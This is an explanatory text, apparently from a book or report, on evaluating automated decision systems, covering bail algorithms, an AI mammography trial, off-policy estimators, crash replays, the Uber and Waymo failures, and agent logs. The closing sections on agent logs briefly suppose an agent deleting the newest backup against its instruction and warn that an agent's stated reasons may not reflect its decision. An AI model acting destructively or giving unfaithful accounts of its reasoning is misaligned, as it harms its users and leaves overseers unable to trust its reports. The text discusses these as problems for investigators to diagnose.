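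Even the most lenient judge can't release a defendant whom the law makes ineligible for bail, so we can't observe what that defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests assuming that experts are right where they consistently make the same choice. This assumption fills in the missing outcomes, but it also hides any mistake that all the judges share, which may be what the evaluator most wants to find.

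Another objection is that judges often set bail instead of simply choosing between release and jail, so the outcome depends on whether the defendant can pay. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this second problem and reported that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These results come only from a simulation in which the algorithm made the final decision.

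### A trial with 105,934 women

A randomised trial assigns each case to a method at random. Apart from the method, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening.

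Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of equal size. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Only women whom the radiologists call back have further tests, so the screening results don't show missed cancers. Measuring interval cancers gets around this selective labels problem because a missed cancer may be diagnosed later as an interval cancer.

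| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse than standard reading. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI support passed the test. But the interval also includes 1, so the lower rate could be due to chance. The second half of The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*, is therefore too strong.

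The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Finding the extra cancers is beneficial only if they would have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks they probably would have, because most were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this view, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small and confined to the breast.

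The best-supported conclusion is that AI-supported reading wasn't much worse at preventing missed cancers and took far less work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. These results are already a good reason to consider using AI support.

MASAI's result applies to the whole procedure, including the radiologists, and to the software it used, Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version may well do better in practice, but MASAI didn't test it.

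### Reweighting old decisions

Running a trial for every new policy would be slow and expensive, and many organisations already have records of thousands of decisions made under an old policy. If the old policy sometimes chose at random, these records can show how a different policy would have done. The standard formula is the inverse-propensity estimate:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

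Here n is the number of recorded cases, xᵢ is the information the system had in case i, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the result. The old policy chose that action with probability μ(aᵢ | xᵢ), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ). V(π) is the average result we would expect from the new policy.

Suppose the old policy chose between actions A and B in 1,000 cases. It chose B with probability 0.2 each time, which came to 200 cases, and 150 of those succeeded. We want to know how a policy that always chooses B would do. Each B case gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, because it stands for itself and four similar cases in which the old policy happened to choose A. The A cases get a weight of zero. The estimate is

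5 × 150 / 1,000 = 75%

We could have got the same answer by dividing 150 by 200. The formula becomes useful when the old policy chose B more often in some kinds of case than in others. Suppose 500 of the cases were easy and 500 were hard. The old policy chose B with probability 0.36 in easy cases and 0.04 in hard ones, so B came up 180 times and 20 times. It succeeded in 144 of the easy cases and 6 of the hard ones. That is still 150 successes out of 200, but the estimate is now

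(144 / 0.36 + 6 / 0.04) / 1,000 = (400 + 150) / 1,000 = 55%

The simple success rate of 75% was too high because the old policy mostly saved B for easy cases.

The estimate also depends heavily on the 20 hard cases. Each has a weight of 25, so one more success among them would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 200 B cases had an effective sample size of 200 when the probability was always 0.2, but it falls to 72 with the unequal probabilities.

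If the old policy had never chosen B in hard cases, no weight could make up for the missing evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that this kind of reweighting in effect keeps only the records that match the new policy. This seriously limits its use for autonomous systems, since many always take the action they calculate to be best, so their logs contain no random choices.

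The operator can fix this by making a small share of low-stakes choices at random and recording the probabilities. Suppose the hospital robot took the lobby on a random 5% of its trips. Over 1,000 trips, it would deliver about 10 fewer samples, because it delivers 70% of samples when it takes the lobby and 90% when it takes the corridor. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the samples are for. A hospital could limit the random choices to samples that are easy to take again.

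### Two chances to be right

Evaluators could instead train a model to predict the result of each action, then average its predictions for the actions that the new policy would choose. This avoids extreme weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the answer. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ { r̂(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

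The first term is the result a model predicts for the new policy's actions. The second corrects this prediction using the model's errors on the actions the old policy took. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces the idea to statisticians' work on incomplete data in the 1970s.

In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose that B succeeds in 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, for a true average of 55%. A poor model predicts 75% and 45%, which averages 60%. In the 180 easy cases, the model predicts 135 successes and there were 144, so the correction is +9 / 0.36 = +25. In the 20 hard cases, it predicts 9 successes and there were 6, so the correction is −3 / 0.04 = −75. Together, these corrections lower the total by 50 successes per 1,000 cases, which brings the estimate down from 60% to the correct 55%.

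The probabilities may be wrong instead, for example because the analyst assumes that the old policy chose B with probability 0.2 in every case. If the model is right, it has no errors to correct, so the wrong weights do no damage. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that the estimate is unbiased if either part is accurate. If both parts are wrong, nothing protects it:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
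|---|---|---|
| Probabilities right | 55% | 55% |
| Probabilities wrong | 55% | 63% |

The combination also reduces the effect of luck. If the old policy had happened to choose B in 30 hard cases instead of 20, with the same 30% success rate, the inverse-propensity estimate would have risen to 62.5%, while the doubly robust estimate with an accurate model would have stayed at 55%.

It still can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, because both the model and the probabilities rely on the recorded information. It also can't create evidence about an action that nobody tried.

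### How medical records can mislead

Medicine has many records and strong reasons to learn from them, but doctors don't choose treatments at random or record the probability of choosing each one. The AI Clinician, a 2018 program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, became a well-known test of whether reweighting could work anyway. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), its developers accepted that "little inference can be drawn" where the program and the doctors chose differently. Those cases matter most for judging whether the program is better than the doctors.

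Reweighting can favour a terrible program. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of one that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose doctors treat all 100 critical patients in a hospital, of whom 40 die, and leave 900 mild cases untreated, of whom 9 die. The new program would treat nobody, so reweighting gives the treated patients a weight of zero and leaves out their 40 deaths. The estimate is then 9 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 49 under the doctors.

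A better statistical method doesn't always help. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained a program on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six drug treatments. Reweighting the records left an effective sample of only 94 patients, about 0.21% of the total, which was too few to be useful. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict how well the new policy would do. On a score based mainly on disability after three months, the program seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When the score also penalised early deterioration, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gains are tiny, but many readers would take a p-value of 0.0002 as strong evidence that they were real.

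Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and risk of deterioration from their condition before treatment, and scored only the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Sicker patients tend to receive more intensive treatment and to end up worse off, so the original score had partly measured how ill patients were before treatment. The study is a single-author preprint based on one country's registry, and Rhee describes the correction as a stress test, not a measurement of the treatments' benefit. Even so, an evaluator should ask for a similar check before accepting that a program outperformed doctors on old records.

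### Replaying events in a simulator

Driverless cars rarely choose at random between braking and swerving, because doing so would be dangerous. Evaluators can instead rebuild a real event in a simulator, change one decision and estimate what would have happened.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) estimates what would have happened in 72 fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users if Waymo's software had replaced one of the drivers. The crashes took place in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash occurred. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, avoiding 82% of the crashes and making another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, as had happened to the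 original driver.

The results are impressive, but the researchers, who all worked for Waymo, ran each simulation only once and didn't model the uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance. The choice of events also favours the software. Every record was of a fatal crash, so a substitute driver could hardly have done worse. In another example of the selective labels problem, the study couldn't include drives that humans completed safely but in which the software would have crashed, because those drives leave no crash report. A fairer test would also replay ordinary drives.

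Replay can also estimate what would have happened if a safety driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulated the few seconds after a trained operator took over from the software, to find out whether the car would have hit something. Over more than 6.1 million miles, the company counted 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 simulated. Leaving out the simulated contacts would have hidden most of the software's apparent mistakes, but including them means that more than half of the total depends on a simulator.

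The estimate depends heavily on how the other people in the simulation behave. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the tested car does. This keeps the replay close to the original event, but it can produce unrealistic crashes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, and in the replay the front one brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car keeps to its recorded speed, it will hit the front car after about 3.2 seconds, although almost any real driver would have braked.

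Evaluators can also simulate how other people would have reacted to a different decision, instead of replaying their recorded movements. A pedestrian who waited for a fast car might have stepped out in front of a slower one, and the recording can't show this because the car was fast. Evaluators should try several plausible reactions and report whether the verdict changes. If a different choice prevents the crash only when everyone else reacts perfectly, the simulation is weak evidence that the original decision was bad.

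The estimate also depends on where the simulation starts. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts it only one reaction time before the failure, because an earlier change could alter the whole course of events. This makes the replay more believable but limits the test to last-moment choices. To judge an earlier choice, such as the Waymo car's approach speed in Santa Monica, an evaluator has to start further back and accept a less certain answer.

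### Choosing a method

| | Cost | Ethics | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | High; MASAI's final results came almost five years after it began | People are exposed to a method that may be worse | Strongest for the version and setting tested |
| Reweighted records | Low if the old policy recorded its probabilities | Exposes nobody to new risk, unless the operator adds random choices | Good if choices were partly random; poor if the reasons are unrecorded |
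| Simulated replay | Moderate; needs a tested simulator and detailed records | Allows tests that would be too dangerous in real life | Depends on how well the simulator models people |

When a trial is possible, its result should usually take precedence over conflicting results from the other two methods. A trial may raise only modest ethical concerns if experts don't know which option is better and the researchers check for harm along the way. The MASAI trial, for example, included a safety analysis of its first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, which was enough to show that detection hadn't dropped.

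But a trial can't measure very rare harms. The fleet described earlier seriously injures a child once in every 50,000 passes of a school queue. If slowing down would halve that risk, a trial using the same test as for the two hospital routes would need about 2.4 million passes in each group. At 5,000 passes a year, completing both groups would take more than 900 years. Replay is more practical, even though its result depends on a model of how children behave.

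### When the system only advises

Many AI systems recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Even an accurate system may achieve nothing, because people may ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice. The evaluator therefore has to compare people who have the advice with people who don't.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants using their age and criminal history. The scores lead to a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the recommendation, and analysed 1,891 first arrests.

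Randomisation makes this comparison possible even though, because of selective labels, nobody knows how many people with cash bail would have behaved well without it. If the two groups of defendants are alike, they contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without a deposit. So if the judge correctly releases 10 fewer of these people per 1,000 when the advice is available, the judge must be needlessly requiring bail from 10 more.

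Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, a judge working without advice releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With advice, the judge releases 590 and 130, respectively. The advice has prevented 20 mistaken releases and caused 10 needless bail orders, a net improvement of 10 decisions. We can calculate this without knowing the total number of needless bail orders in either group. If we count a needless bail order as twice as bad as a mistaken release, the benefit disappears, since 20 − 2 × 10 = 0. The evaluator has to choose and defend that weight.

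In the real trial, the judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75% after seeing it. The advice didn't significantly change how often the judge was right, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They used interim data and present the results to illustrate their method. The method also assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge in the next.

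Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the PSA alone with the judge. Because the PSA never made the final decision, they could calculate only a range for the difference, and this range narrows as the judge and the PSA agree more often. The range still showed that the PSA alone would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. For violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall.

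That doesn't necessarily mean the PSA is worse at identifying dangerous defendants. In the group where the judge didn't see its advice, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases and the judge required it in 25%. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers didn't hold the release rate equal, so some of the PSA's extra errors may come from a stricter threshold. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so releasing everyone would score well if all errors counted the same. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than a needless bail order should repeat the comparison with more weight on violent crimes before rejecting the PSA.

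## Finding the cause of a bad decision and checking the repair

Engineers need to know why a system made a bad decision before they can fix it. If a hospital robot carries a blood sample to a jammed door, the cause may be a dirty camera, a wrong prediction, or a nurse who sent it there. Each cause needs a different repair, and making the wrong one leaves the robot as likely to fail as before.

### Sorting the possible faults

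Sparrow and colleagues, who wrote their 2018 report at the Institute for Defense Analyses, sort faults by the stage at which the decision went wrong: perceiving, reasoning or selecting. They add faults in the training data, in the way people and machines work together, and in the world model, which is the store of information about the surroundings that all three stages use. For the robot at the jammed door, the scheme looks like this:

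| Fault | What happened | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed perception | The camera image shows a jammed door, but the software labels it "open" | Raw images and the labels the software gave them |
| Poor reasoning | The software knows the door is jammed but predicts that it will open in time | The predicted result of each route |
| Bad selection | The robot correctly predicts a long delay and takes the corridor anyway | The options it compared and how it scored them |
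| Incomplete world model | The robot has nowhere to store whether a door works | A list of what the world model can hold |
| Incorrect world model | The robot's map wrongly lists the door as repaired | The map's contents at the time and the door's real state |
| Faulty training data | The training images included no jammed doors | The training images and their labels |
| Failure between human and machine | The robot alerts a nurse, who assumes it will find another route by itself | The alert, what the nurse saw, and the time of any reply |

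The order of checking matters. If the software labelled a jammed door "open", the selection rule may be sound, in which case rewriting it will make the robot worse.

An incomplete world model is easy to miss because everything in it may be true. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that decides how to brake using only the grip it measures at its wheels. It may brake badly on ice because it has no information about temperature or recent weather. Better reasoning can't make up for the missing information, so the repair may require a new sensor.

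It can also be hard to tell a bad learning algorithm from bad training data. A program that learned what cats look like from pictures of house cats and tigers may not recognise a cougar, even though its code has no bug. When an event is rare, developers often repeat the few examples they have of it. Testing the program on examples held back from training then reveals little, because the test sets all look alike. Engineers may have to try several algorithms and data sets to find the cause.

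Sometimes a person and a machine each follow a plan that would have worked, but the plans conflict, so it would be a mistake to blame only the person or only the machine.

Engineers can reduce some failures only by making something else worse. Sparrow and colleagues describe a radar that mistakes objects moving in the wind for slow vehicles. Raising its detection threshold reduces the false alarms but makes it miss more real vehicles. Investigators should therefore ask whether engineers can fix a problem outright or must accept such a tradeoff.

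### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes faults at almost every stage.

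The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the sensors had worked. But the software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. The errors in perception therefore led to poor reasoning, but the reasoning also had flaws of its own.

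The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph. To stop in time, it needed to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact. Removing the delay might have saved her life, but avoiding the collision also required the software to detect the danger sooner.

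The delay was a trade-off, and Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that the delay created. She was looking at her phone. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A more attentive operator might have prevented this crash, but the car would still have been unable to recognise a person walking a bicycle.

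### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its folding stop sign is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour on 17 October 2025 because of media reports. Waymo's cars hadn't hit anyone while passing a bus, so crash rates didn't reveal the problem.

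Waymo explains one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This had not led them to pass school buses until a software release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. The release was dated 20 August 2025, and most cars received it in mid-September. After the update, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on because they determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

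These cars had perceived the bus well enough to yield to it. Their reasoning was poor because they wrongly predicted that they were in the way. Their selection of an action was also bad, because a car should stay stopped for a loading school bus even if it is in the way. According to the recall report, Waymo's fix changes the selection so that cars no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. The report also mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't say whether Waymo corrected the predictions. If Waymo didn't, the same prediction error could still cause trouble in other situations.

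Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. Its own monitoring had also found an earlier case, on 22 September, which didn't lead to a citation.

Other violations may have had different causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's public schools had counted six cases since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any that happened before it.

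Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the company believed its updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this area.

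NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the next case, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

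This looks like a failure between human and machine, but investigators can't choose a repair from that alone. The worker may have seen a blurred or delayed picture, or misread a clear one. The question was also badly designed, because "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Investigators need the images the worker saw, the timing of the messages, and the car's estimate of whether the lights were flashing. If the car had rated flashing lights as almost certain, a single "No" shouldn't have overruled that estimate.

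The November fix was for cars that moved because their software determined they were in the way. But according to the NTSB, the car in January moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. The fix could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the January violation.

### Why most of the violations could come after a successful fix

NHTSA opened a recall query into the fix, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026, when it closed its first investigation. The agency will also look for the causes of the violations that followed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential but disclosed that most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made "significant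 improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before NHTSA opened its query. If all of NHTSA's incidents fall within those two periods, a majority after the fix means only that the weekly number was more than 9/35, or about a quarter, of what it had been. The fix could have prevented nearly three-quarters of the weekly violations, or none of them.

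The weekly number also depends on the size of the fleet. The right measure of exposure here is encounters, the occasions on which a car meets a stopped school bus with its signals on. Here is an invented example:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Encounters per week | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total encounters | 18,000 | 140,000 |
| Violations | 18 | 28 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 1.0 | 0.2 |

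In this example, 61% of the violations happen after the fix, even though the fix (or something else that changed at the same time) has cut the rate by 80%. With a shrinking fleet, a useless fix could appear to work.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer mentions "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". This is the closest thing to an encounter count, but it is too vague to calculate a violation rate. He also doesn't define an encounter, and including buses that are just driving would make the rate look lower.

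The same article reports at least 24 violations in Austin by January 2026, at least four of them after the update. That suggests a drop from about 1.5 a week to 0.6, with about 20 violations in the first 13 school weeks and four in the next seven or so. The drop is encouraging but weak evidence that the update helped, because three more violations after it would raise the later rate to 1.0 a week.

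Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the Austin district. But human drivers also meet far more school buses. At the pace of those first 20 weeks, Waymo's cars would commit about 43 violations in a 36-week school year. If human drivers commit 10,000, Waymo's cars would have a lower rate per encounter only if they accounted for more than about 0.4% of all encounters with school buses. Waymo didn't report in its statement whether they do.

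The lack of citations since March is encouraging but doesn't prove that the fix worked. Somebody has to notice a violation and issue the citation, which is easier in a district whose buses have cameras on their stop arms. Schools were also closed for part of that time. As of 20 November 2026, the recall query was still open. The public doesn't know how many violations there were, how many had the original cause, or whether the fix failed.

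### How to check a repair

Engineers should first reproduce the fault by feeding the sensor data from a real violation into the old software and checking that it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the replay has left out something important, and the new software's success on it would be weak evidence that the repair works. Uber ran its revised software on the sensor data from Tempe and told the NTSB that the new version would have detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking about half a second later. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed how its software handled that sequence of events, but engineers can tune software to pass a case they already know.

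They should therefore test variations of the case. For a school bus, they might change the number of lanes, the light, the direction of the bus and the behaviour of nearby cars, and hide part of the stop arm behind a van. For the failure in January, they should also test how the car handles wrong, late and missing answers from the remote worker.

Some of the tests should require the car to move. Waymo's fix limits a feature that gets cars out of the way, and a car that now stays stopped too often might block an ambulance. Engineers should also repeat the school-bus tests after every software release. The August release changed the way cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and a team testing only those predictions could easily have missed the effect on school buses.

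The evaluator can then compare violation rates in real use. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs 30,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks.

Installing a fix gradually can provide a fairer comparison, because cars with and without it are on the road at the same time. Ideally, the company would choose at random which cars get it first. But Waymo's installation took only 12 days. At 3,000 encounters a week and one violation per 1,000 encounters, even the whole unrepaired fleet would have had only about five violations in that time, too few for a useful comparison. A slower installation would have produced better evidence, but Waymo was right to hurry, because delay would have left a known fault in cars that drive past children.

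Evaluators should also sort the violations by cause. The fix has failed if cars still drive off because their software classifies them as being in the way. If that cause has disappeared but remote workers' wrong answers still lead to violations, the fix has worked and Waymo has another fault to repair. NHTSA has asked about the causes of the later incidents, so its findings could be much more informative than the total number of violations.

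### Flight recorders for robots

Investigators can only sort faults in this way if someone decided in advance what the system should record. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, later published IEEE 7001, a standard that sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A hospital buying a robot could use these levels to specify how transparent the robot must be.

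A recent Waymo recall shows why video of an accident isn't enough to find its cause. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car may have stopped tracking the officer once the view was blocked, or it may have kept tracking the officer but misjudged what the directions still allowed. Video from the street would look the same in both cases, but a recording of the car's world model could show which one happened.

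Recorders can intrude on privacy, as when a hospital robot's cameras film patients, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that limits on space, weight and power can restrict what a machine records. Someone also has to translate the world model into terms that people can compare with reality, which is especially hard when one neural network handles every stage. Outsiders need access to the recorded data, which the manufacturer usually holds, so regulators should settle the terms of access before an accident happens.

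### Reading the logs of AI agents

AI agents are easier to record than cars in some ways, because much of what they do is text and calls to software tools. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording this activity and analysing the logs. Logs can cover a whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or messages between agents. They may include inputs and results, times and costs, the agent's changing state, its permissions, and any plans or reasons it wrote down.

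Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old backups and the agent deletes the newest one. If the log contains wrong dates returned by a tool, the agent received bad information. If the dates were correct but the agent's plan listed the newest backup as old, the agent reasoned poorly. Another agent may have passed on the task without the instruction to keep the latest copy, and investigators would need a record of the agents' messages to discover this. They might also find from the permission records that the agent was wrongly allowed to delete that backup.

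Developers can build logging into the agent's software or intercept its traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway that handles every tool call. Built-in logging can capture plans and internal state. Interception misses those but doesn't require access to the agent's internals, so an outside evaluator can use it more easily. Having both seems worthwhile for an agent that can delete important files, since a disagreement between the two logs would be a warning.

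The next step is to organise the records so that an analyst can trace the deletion back through the calls that led to it. Researchers have developed methods to find unusual runs and to predict and diagnose failures, and some now use language models to read the logs. Wang and colleagues caution that a detailed log may still lack the evidence to support a conclusion. Logs in the same format can also mean different things. One system might record "success" when a tool finishes running, and another only when the tool has done what the user wanted. The reasons a system writes for its decision need particular care, because they may not be what produced it.

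An analyst can test a suspected cause by restarting the agent from just before the mistake and changing only that cause. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun isn't enough. Suppose an agent deleted the newest backup, and the analyst suspects that wrong dates led it to do so. If it deletes that backup in 18 of 20 reruns with the wrong dates and in 1 of 20 with the right ones, the dates were very probably the cause. If it does so about as often with either set, correcting the dates won't fix the problem.

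## Scoring the steps an AI agent takes

Investigators usually read an agent's log because something has gone wrong. Evaluators also need to grade successful runs, since some will be lucky passes, in which the agent completed the task by a poor procedure. A process score is a grade for the steps an agent took, not for its final result.

An agent works in turns. In each one, the language model writes reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. The evaluator saves all of this, along with the final state of any files the agent changed. The simplest way to grade the run is to have a program test the finished work and ignore the steps. A rubric, or list of graded criteria, can cover every step as well. The evaluator can also compare the run with earlier runs that succeeded. People can do the grading, but reading thousands of long logs is slow, so evaluators often give the job to another AI model.

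### A run of six turns

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, describe a benchmark that grades both the result and the steps. Its 320 tasks include reconciling sales records, planning trips and diagnosing server faults, using simulated services such as email and calendars. For each turn, an AI grader gives four marks between 0 and 1: g for whether the turn serves the task, e for efficiency, i for how well the agent uses its information, and v for whether it checks its results. The score for the turn is

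turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score is the average over all turns. Because g multiplies everything else, a completely irrelevant turn scores zero however efficient it was.

A rubric for each task describes five levels of each mark. In the sales task, an agent gets the highest mark for efficiency if it reads all three files at once, and the lowest if it reads them line by line. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest, using these as a pattern, and people then reviewed the model's rubrics.

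In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag described in it:

| Turn | What the agent did | g | e | i | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the experiment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2 | Opened a relevant page but took only part of what it needed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
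| 4 | Found the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared it with other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6 | Gave the correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

The third turn, for example, scores 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. The run's process score is the average of its six turns, 0.662. To pass, a run needs a process score of at least 0.60 and a task score, which grades the result, of at least 0.75. This run passed because its task score was perfect and its process score was high enough. If the agent had opened one more page as useless as the third, the process score would have fallen to 0.577 and the run would have failed, even with the same correct answer.

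That seems harsh for a few wasted seconds. The agent may also have had good reason to expect the page to be relevant, in which case the low mark for turn 3 shows slight outcome bias.

Wu and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is weakest at checking results, which v measures. But in this run, v is 0.5, which they describe as the default, for every turn before the last. Its average is therefore only 0.57, although the agent compared several sources and checked its answer. If the grader often uses this default, the marks may understate how well the models check results.

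### What ClawTrack found

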